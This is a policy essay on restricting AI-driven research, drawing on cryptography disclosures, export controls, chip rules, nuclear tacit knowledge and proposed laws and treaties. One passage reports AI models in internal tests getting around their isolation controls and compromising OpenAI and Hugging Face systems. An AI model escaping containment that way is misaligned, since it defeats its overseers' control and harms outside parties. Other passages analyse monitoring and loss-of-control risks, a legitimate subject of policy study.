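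Other results did affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones) and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about some current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US government adopted to resist future quantum computers.

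The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not explain how the safeguards would distinguish an attack from an honest test. This could be a problem for academics because, as the companies point out, people trust a cryptographic system after it has survived repeated attempts to break it.

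The government apparently wanted more than this. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering three further measures:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work;
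- a first look for the agency at any significant findings;
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026) was less sure in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that every company had paused. He reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

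Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure so that companies have time to repair their systems before attackers learn the details, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography became strong through open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser welcomed the findings about lattice-based cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption, that Anthropic made with AI and published on 30 November. They included a new quantum attack, but it would need astronomical computing resources to threaten today's systems. Goldwasser has a commercial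 interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

This is the foreign-availability argument again, but the question is now whether foreigners can discover the same thing rather than buy it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If a Chinese laboratory were working on the same problems, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead. Every rival also learned from the public announcement that there was something to find.

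The fear of theft is the best reason for the pause. If Chinese spies can copy an American company's results, but Chinese researchers couldn't soon reach those results themselves, stopping the work delays China too. A short pause therefore makes sense while the companies improve their security, but a long one is much harder to justify because defenders also need to know which systems are weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said in a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions.

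Formal rules might not survive a lawsuit. The *Bernstein* panel noted that the government can justify a prior restraint on national security grounds only in extremely rare cases, where publication would cause direct and immediate harm. The NSA's finding of no immediate and widespread threat would make such harm hard to prove for most research. If companies pause voluntarily, there is no government restriction for courts to review.

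The case for secrecy about these weaknesses is stronger than the case for limiting help with AI research, because defenders have a specific repair to make, which is to adopt the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Once most organisations have switched, a stolen or rediscovered attack will be much less useful, although it could still expose old messages that someone had recorded. Delaying the theft or rediscovery of an attack by six months could therefore prevent a lot of harm. But when Anthropic slows a rival's AI research by six months, the rival's model is just as dangerous when it arrives, unless governments or developers have used the time to prepare.

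The target is also easier to describe, because a request to break a named cipher has a clear purpose, while code for training a large model could serve almost any AI project. But an attacker can remove the cipher's name and present the task as pure mathematics. A classifier that also blocked such problems would obstruct number theorists, much as Anthropic's classifier obstructs safety researchers.

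The two restrictions also burden different people. Under the limit on Fable 5, Anthropic can still use its best models for its own AI research. The pause in cryptography stops the leading companies' own work, so it can't widen their lead, and Reuters' sources say it has frustrated their researchers. Some foreign cryptographers at these companies could lose access to their own results if the government classifies the work.

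## Controls on technical help from people: satellites and chip factories

The encryption rules mostly restricted software, which anyone could copy once it was abroad. Other US rules restrict technical help itself. An American engineer can break them by telling a foreign customer why a machine failed, without handing over equipment or secret documents. An AI model that debugs a training run gives much the same help, so these rules are the closest older parallel to an assistance limit. The US government applied them to Chinese rockets in the 1990s and has applied a newer version to Chinese chip factories since 2022.

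### Advice on a failed rocket

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed 22 seconds after launch, destroying a communications satellite from the American company Loral. The state-owned launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, blamed a broken wire in the guidance system. An insurance broker insisted that outsiders check this explanation before insurers would cover further launches from China.

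Great Wall asked a senior Loral executive to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral and its American rival Hughes, along with several European experts. They questioned the Chinese investigators in California and Beijing, and concluded that the broken wire didn't fully explain the data the rocket had sent back. Their report suggested two other possible locations for the fault and recommended testing all three. Great Wall's engineers ran the tests, ruled out the broken wire and traced the failure to an amplifier in one of the locations the reviewers had suggested.

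The reviewers asked questions and proposed tests but gave China no rocket parts. The State Department still regarded the review as a "defence service", because satellite launchers and ballistic missiles use similar guidance systems. Defence services need the department's approval, which Loral and Hughes did not have. Claude gave Anthropic help similar to the reviewers' when it tracked down the setting that was crashing training jobs.

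Companies need this approval even if everything their engineers say is public knowledge, whereas the deemed-export rule exempts published information. A defence-service rule for AI could therefore cover a model that turns a dozen public papers into working code for one user, which the deemed-export rule mostly can't. The government would still have to define the forbidden project, which is harder for a frontier model than for a missile.

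Officials learned about the review too late to stop it. A Loral engineer faxed a draft of the report to Beijing on 7 May 1996 and the final version three days later. No official had seen either. A Defense Department analyst learned of the review the following week from a trade newspaper.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Defense Department concluded that the reviewers very likely led China to the true cause of the crash. Loral told the government that the harm appeared to be minimal. In 1998 a team from several agencies took a middle position, saying the report may have helped China find the cause sooner. The team worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose failures and could apply those methods to every later rocket and missile. By October 2003 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row,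 but its engineers had also had seven years to improve the rockets on their own.

In January 2002, years after the advice, Loral agreed to a $20 million civil penalty with the U.S. Department of State over unauthorised defence services, without admitting or denying the charges. It could spend part of the penalty on improving its own compliance. The Washington Times (2002) reported that Loral would pay $14 million as a fine, spread over seven years without interest, and that the Justice Department had ended its investigation without prosecuting.

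Hughes faced a broader case that also covered a failed Chinese launch in January 1995. Officials said in the *State Department Daily Press Briefing* (2003) that Hughes and Boeing Satellite Systems, which had taken over Hughes's satellite business, had acted despite repeated warnings. The two companies settled 123 charges for $32 million in March 2003, according to SpaceNews.

These fines were small for the industry. Loral's contract for the series that included the lost satellite was worth nearly $1 billion, about 50 times its penalty. Losing access to China probably hurt Loral more, because the State Department had not let it export anything on the munitions list there since December 1998.

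### Restricting help and restricting satellites

Congress responded to the scandal by returning commercial communications satellites, along with all related equipment, to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999. The government had moved the satellites to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list in 1996. Items on the munitions list are subject to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

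Loral and Hughes had already needed approval for their advice before this change, so Congress didn't have to reclassify satellites to make such advice illegal. The new rule mainly affected ordinary sales, including sales to allies:

| | Restriction on help | Restriction on satellites |
|---|---|---|
| What needs State Department approval | Advice, training or repairs for foreign rockets and missiles | Sale of a satellite or its parts to any foreign customer |
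| In 1996–1999 | In force | Commerce Department rules applied to commercial communications satellites |
| Where foreigners could turn instead | Engineers in Europe and elsewhere | Manufacturers in Europe and elsewhere |
| After 2014 | In force | Commerce Department rules apply to most commercial satellites |

The satellite rule did have one useful side effect. If American satellites no longer fly on Chinese rockets, American engineers have no reason to investigate when a Chinese rocket crashes. Foreign experts could still investigate, and a British member of the review wrote the technical section of the 1996 report.

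The satellite rule was expensive for American companies. In a Commerce Department survey for the Air Force Research Laboratory's study, companies estimated that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to about 17% of the foreign sales they did make. They said they lost the sales mainly because licence applications took so long. The government refused fewer than 1% of ITAR applications in those years.

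The Bureau of Industry and Security's follow-up, *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), estimated lost sales opportunities at $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. It also cited the 2007 study's finding that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005.

The rule probably doesn't explain that whole fall. American companies launched two unusually large fleets of communications satellites, Iridium and Globalstar, in the late 1990s, which raised the starting point. The estimates of lost sales also came from companies that wanted looser rules. But foreign competitors plainly saw an opportunity, because they advertised "ITAR-free" products without American parts. One American company reported that a foreign rival had developed an ITAR-free satellite so that customers could launch it on a Chinese Long March rocket.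 Foreign buyers could therefore keep using Chinese rockets, while American manufacturers lost the business.

The sales figures combine the costs of both restrictions, but the waiting times give some idea of the burden of licensing help. By 2006 companies were waiting more than three months on average for approval of a technical assistance agreement, which they need before giving controlled advice or training. The reforms they proposed included special procedures for resolving faults, and changes to the agreements they needed for meetings, insurance and phone calls. A similar wait would remove most of the value of an AI research assistant, since a developer with a crashed training run needs an answer within hours.

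Export controls also hurt research. In the 2014 survey, 28% of the 46 universities that used the export control system had changed their research spending because of them, compared with 9% of companies. One university could no longer put student-built instruments on foreign rockets because its partners abroad didn't want to deal with ITAR. Companies also avoided sales that may have been legal. One large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it couldn't work out whether it needed a licence.

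After 15 years, the government relaxed its control of most satellite hardware but not of the advice that had started the scandal. In January 2013 Congress let the president take satellites off the munitions list again, and in 2014 the State and Commerce Departments moved most commercial satellites and their parts back under Commerce's control. They kept the ban on satellite exports to China. They also kept help with analysing a foreign launch failure under ITAR, regardless of who made the satellite.

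### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on 7 October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also restricted what American engineers could do. The most advanced chip factories use many Dutch and Japanese machines, which American engineers often install and repair, and US export law doesn't cover all of these machines.

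The rule applied to "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone who is physically in the United States. From 12 October, according to Gibson Dunn (2022), a law firm, they needed a licence to do any of three things for a factory in China that makes advanced chips:

- send it equipment or materials that US export law doesn't otherwise cover;
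- help someone else to send them;
- service such equipment.

Working for a Chinese chip company was not itself on the list. But many jobs there became legally risky, because an American manager who approved the purchase of a Japanese machine, for example, might count as helping to send it.

Earlier rules on Americans' activities generally applied only when the person knew the work would contribute to a weapon. The bureau argued that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that an engineer often can't know this. The new rule therefore depended on what kind of chip the factory made, regardless of how the chips were used. For some items, Americans also needed a licence if they couldn't find out how advanced the chips were.

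The bureau said it would normally refuse licences, but would consider applications individually for factories in China that belonged to American or certain allied companies. It expected the rule on help to lead to only five extra applications a year. The rule could still have affected many people, because companies rarely apply for a licence they expect the government to refuse.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese manufacturer of memory chips. The government didn't have to monitor engineers' emails or movements, because large employers knew which of their staff were American and which factories they visited, and had too much business in the United States to risk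 breaking the rule.

In October 2023 Commerce exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in most allied countries, unless the company had a majority owner from China or another arms-embargoed country. By then the Netherlands and Japan had tightened their own controls on chipmaking machines, so the United States had less need to control ASML through its American staff. The rule still covered Americans who worked directly for Chinese companies.

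An AI company could copy only part of this design. A chip factory stays in one place, and the companies that service its machines know roughly what it makes. Anthropic usually knows much less about the project behind a request. If it had to refuse help whenever it couldn't rule out frontier development, it would turn away most researchers who asked about training a model.

### Hiring the engineers

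A Chinese company that can't hire an American engineer can hire someone else with the same experience. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where, by early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the tiny circuits on advanced chips. Only ASML had mastered the technology, and it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

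China's recruitment drive began in 2019, with signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home. The Shenzhen team sought out Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties to lose. The engineers worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. Two people who knew about the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them.

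The 2022 US rule didn't cover a Chinese citizen who had worked for ASML in the Netherlands and then moved to Shenzhen. ASML had confidentiality agreements with its staff, but European privacy law limits how far a company can track former employees, and Chinese courts are unlikely to help. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) mentions a China watcher who saw the Shenzhen project as a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch government has been preparing rules for screening people who work with sensitive technology.

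The prototype is evidence that the controls leaked, but also that they caused delay. As of December 2025 it could generate the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. It was much cruder than ASML's machines, mostly because the team couldn't get mirrors and lenses as precise as those from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. They also said export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

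ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines followed in 2019. China's prototype came about 24 years after ASML's. If it produces chips in 2030, the gap will have shrunk to about 11 years, although ASML's machines will have improved in the meantime. Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to match the West on chips, so taking only five years would be much faster than expected. But the 2030 forecast comes from anonymous insiders, and the hardest engineering may still lie ahead.

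The laboratory needed parts as well as engineers. It took some from older ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries and used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The engineers knew what to build, but a shortage of precise optics kept them from building it well. This suggests that controls on equipment can still cause delays after controls on knowledge have failed. The same is probably true of AI, because a developer with excellent research help still needs to buy or rent chips.

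### Why written instructions are not enough

The Shenzhen laboratory paid so much for retired engineers because a good deal of what they knew was tacit, meaning that it was hard to put into instructions, like how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a nuclear bomb also depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of the first American bomb, interviews with nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and the experience of countries that built bombs later.

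The physicists who planned the first bomb badly underestimated the practical work. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that Robert Oppenheimer wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within about three years, his laboratory at Los Alamos had around 3,000 technical staff. They had to learn to purify and shape new metals, and to design a gun light enough for an aircraft that could still bring two pieces of uranium together fast enough.

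Written plans saved later bomb builders less time than one might expect. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviets spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skills don't explain the whole delay. Britain took even longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

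A comparison within the United States avoids some of these complications. In 1952 the government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that their first two test devices failed badly. They had chosen unusual designs, but they also lacked experience.

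MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this history that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, the remaining documents wouldn't be enough to make them again, and people would partly have to reinvent them. But they also gave three reasons not to exaggerate the effect. Later builders know roughly how hard the task is, they can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb. Dennis similarly thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it.

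Skills can also be built into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Companies later built that skill into equipment that a laboratory can now buy and learn to operate fairly quickly.

A frontier model may give similar help with AI research. An engineer who has run many large training jobs learns which fault to suspect first. A model trained on thousands of debugging problems can have some of the same judgment, and customers can use that judgment without developing it themselves. The comparison is limited because the most valuable experience at a leading company may never appear in a model's training data. Buyers of advanced equipment also need skilled operators. Iraq bought some of the best equipment available for its nuclear programme, but its staff still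 had to learn how to make it work.

### A few experts or one model

The scarcity of experts makes their help easier to control. Dennis estimates that the United States had only about 50 fully experienced nuclear weapons designers at the height of the Cold War, and that training one takes about ten years. A government can learn who these experts are and track their travel. Each can work for only one or two employers at a time, and moving to another country disrupts their lives.

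These limits on human experts don't apply to a model. Fifty designers who each work 2,000 hours a year work 100,000 hours in total. A thousand copies of a model running day and night would reach that total in just over four days. An hour of a model's work may accomplish less than an hour of an expert's, but the copies can help a thousand projects at once, and the provider can add more copies as soon as it has the chips to run them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea that a skill could die out with its last practitioners also doesn't apply to an ability that a company can store as a file.

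Every request to a closed model, however, passes through its provider's systems. Anthropic can check a question before Claude answers it, keep a record and close the account. The Defense Department, by contrast, learned about Loral's advice only after it had been faxed to Beijing, and ASML can't monitor what a former employee says in Shenzhen. Anthropic can also change the rules for every user on the same day, while a court case against one engineer may take years.

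A provider can also withdraw future help more completely than an employer can, because an engineer who changes jobs keeps their knowledge and can teach it to others. A developer that loses access to Claude keeps the code and advice it has already received, but can't ask Claude about later failures. If Claude had done most of the debugging, the developer's staff might also have learned less than the Chinese engineers who worked with the reviewers in 1996, and losing access would then set them back further.

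These advantages depend on recognising the customer. The 1996 reviewers knew they were advising a Chinese rocket company because they met its engineers and toured its factories. ASML's staff know which factory they are visiting. Anthropic has a complete record of the conversation, which is better evidence of the help given than an export officer has, but it often has worse evidence of who received that help. It may have only a false name for the person asking, as it found during the distillation campaigns.

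Restricting help also works only if the provider is the only good source of it. With nuclear weapons, a few dozen people in one country had the relevant experience, and other governments with such experts had their own reasons to keep them at home. But several companies sell access to frontier models, and a developer that runs an open-weight one has no outside provider to log or block its requests.

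## Proposals to limit AI-driven research inside the leading companies

In June 2026, Anthropic limited outsiders' use of Fable 5 for frontier model development but remained free to use its own best model for the same work. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI proposed the reverse in a post quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He wrote that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI, while making it available to everybody else. He said the frontier would then stop moving "by definition".

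### Testing Howard's rule

The frontier would stop advancing only if no other developer could pass the leader, but the rule gives every other developer the best available research assistant. The leader would also keep advancing, because it could use its second-best model and, in the earlier illustration, keep 90% of its speed. Suppose a follower with the same chips and staff starts four months behind. It would gain a tenth of a month each month and catch up after 40 months, and until then the frontier would advance at 90% of its former pace. If the leader gave up all AI help, it would keep 60% of its speed, and the follower would catch up after ten months.

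At that point the rule would apply to the follower instead, and the former leader could use the follower's model. Progress would continue, but more slowly than without the rule. If two companies were level, the rule would hardly slow either of them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index in mid-November, so each company could have used the other's model for its research, if the other had been willing to sell it for that purpose.

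Companies behind the leaders would clearly gain. That is useful if the main danger is concentrated power, but a careless developer would also get all the help that Anthropic's limit is meant to withhold.

The rule would weaken the incentive to build the best model, because the leader could still sell it but would be paying to train a model that only its rivals could use for research. The leader might aim for second place instead, which Howard would presumably welcome because it would slow the race. It might also keep its strongest model secret. In August 2026 Anthropic had a model stronger than any it had released, and a ranking of public models would not have included it. Enforcing the rule would therefore require someone inside the company to check for such models, which Howard's short post doesn't mention.

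Anthropic told Fortune that its safeguards protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Protecting that lead is a reason to refuse some customers, but it doesn't answer Howard's complaint about Anthropic's own use of its models. His rule is weak as a policy, but he has identified a real gap in Anthropic's policy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

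Anthropic had partly addressed that gap a few days earlier in *When AI builds itself*, where it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it proposed none of these, while Howard's rule specifies at least a trigger.

Anthropic (2026) published a more concrete policy framework the same month. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as the risk that automated research could make those three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and it would also cover internal models that are substantially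 riskier than the ones they sell. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish a review.

These are mainly duties to disclose, so a company could automate as much of its research as it liked, provided it reported the risk. The framework also gives lawmakers options for stopping dangerous models. Under one, an agency could ban further deployments if a company skipped its evaluations, or if the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

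The draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress was narrower still. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research isn't on that list, so the government could act on it only once it led to one of the listed dangers.

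On 30 November, Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some.

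Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which starts when a model that advances the frontier finishes training. This version applies Howard's rule temporarily but does not promise access for everyone else.

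In the earlier illustration, a company that works with its older model loses a tenth of a day for each day of waiting, so the 14-day wait would set it back 1.4 days per new model, and a 60-day wait would set it back six. Gould and Bostock (2026) get larger numbers in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, because they use a forecasting model in which faster research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Neither calculation comes close to the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might add.

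Besides slowing development overall, a waiting period gives staff time to study a model before it helps build the next one. But a law would have to define which research counts as improving future models, since a better way to supervise AI agents, for example, might make them both safer and more useful. The law would also have to cover unfinished models, or a company could use a nearly complete one before the waiting period began.

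Anthropic gave up more in its other step, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff moved to safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Unlike the wait, this is a single delay, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

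OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each capability threshold. The thresholds could use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicted better would have a lower perplexity. Every company could run the same test on the same text. However, the later stages of training teach a model to reason and work as an agent, and those gains might barely affect its perplexity.

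*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post, calls the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems fair while nobody has set a threshold or chosen who enforces it. OpenAI had been more specific in September about when checks should happen. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The requirement would apply during development, well before release.

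### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
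|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main trigger | Internal or external deployment | Release, which needs approval | Evaluation finds a dangerous model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Licence for each advanced model | No |
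| Direct limits on AI-driven research | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with research inside the companies. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

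Inputs such as computing power are fairly easy to measure in advance, but a company could stay within a limit on them and still make rapid progress by finding better methods. A limit on capabilities would cover that progress, but a company may not know how capable a model is until the model is trained. CAISI would therefore have to test unfinished models, or let companies train models that exceed the limit and then stop them from using those models.

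Testing before internal deployment covers risks that a check at release would miss. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so it would do little about a powerful model that a company kept for its own research.

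The SAFE draft's biggest weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 23-fold before those measures took effect. The draft also has only one Republican backer, Maloy.

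### A treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, wants to stop much more of this work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

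At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size couldn't break the ban quickly. But better methods would weaken the ban over time. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would fit under the limit in less than seven years.

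The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The ban would include work on more efficient training methods, and on training across scattered computers or on consumer hardware. It would apply from the start, whatever today's models can do, and last until AI development could proceed without the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent. It would cover both a mathematician working alone and a team of AI agents at Anthropic.

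The draft agreement would rely on chip tracking for much of the verification of training runs. Research is harder to verify because a new training method can begin as a page of equations, so for research the draft relies on national laws and several kinds of checks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### What an inspector could see

An evaluator inside a company could look at its computing records, which show how many chips each job used and for how long. A frontier training run is hard to hide from someone with these records, since it may occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The evaluator could use them to confirm that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, for example. The records are much less useful for spotting a new idea, which researchers might test on a few chips for a day among thousands of similar jobs. It is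 also hard to tell from the records whether AI agents are doing research or serving customers, since both use chips in much the same way.

Logs of requests to the model would be more useful for enforcing a waiting period. The evaluator could check which teams had used a new model in its first 14 days and look up the project behind each request, which Anthropic's classifiers can't do for an outside customer. The company controls the logs and could run an unrecorded copy of the model, but the evaluator could compare the logs with the computing records and ask about chips that were busy for no recorded reason.

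An evaluator of human oversight can record how many changes a person approved and how long each review took, but it is hard to judge whether the person understood the changes. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck in its work. Requiring careful review would therefore slow research, which would give companies a strong reason to make the reviews superficial.

Some evidence would have to come from employees, who may know that a manager told a team to start using a model early or described a project misleadingly. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous reporting channels and forbid retaliation, but staff who own shares in the company still have a reason to keep quiet. No record would show that a researcher had picked up an idea from the new model during a safety project and later used it to make the next model more capable.

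METR's uncertainty in its November assessment of Anthropic suggests that even full access wouldn't settle every question. In The Straits Times' summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If evaluators can't measure AI's contribution precisely, a limit on overall capability growth is easier to enforce than a limit on the growth that AI causes.

Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A company could still prefer evaluators it expected to be lenient. The SAFE draft avoids this problem by using government staff as evaluators, which seems feasible if the agency can hire enough experts, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

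These proposals assume that the inspector knows where to look. Anthropic points out that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Goldstein thinks an international pause would require governments to monitor the chip supply chain, including with physical verification devices.

### China, free inquiry and regulatory capture

The most common objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. One estimate put Chinese models 90 days behind. If Gould and Bostock are right, American companies that observed a 60-day wait alone would lose more than that whole lead by the time superintelligence arrived, and with a 14-day wait they would lose about two-fifths of it. Amodei rejects a full pause because of this objection. He would keep the chip export controls, which hold Chinese developers back, while seeking a safety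 agreement with China. The two governments have already set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so the lead might shrink by less than calculated. This is a good defence of a short wait, but a 90-day wait would be risky unless China agreed to something similar.

The objection about free inquiry applies far more to the treaty than to Anthropic's framework or a waiting period. The framework's spending and revenue thresholds exempt almost every university, and a waiting period would leave academics free to study and publish whatever they liked, whereas the treaty would restrict their research on training methods. Its defenders can reply that nobody can withdraw a training method once it is public, and that a cap on computing would fail without the research ban. They are probably right, but then the treaty can't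 protect both its cap and open research on training methods. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face the free-speech objections that courts raised against the encryption rules.

Critics also suspect the companies of writing rules to suit themselves. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want to become federally protected monopolies before they have to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. The companies can point out that a waiting period restricts whoever has the newest and strongest model, and that Anthropic adopted one before any law required it. But if CAISI let every company improve at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead, whereas a fixed ceiling would let the others catch up.

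Companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the October draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Amodei's November proposals are considerably stronger, so the best evidence of what Anthropic wants will be whether it supports the SAFE draft's limits on Anthropic's own research.
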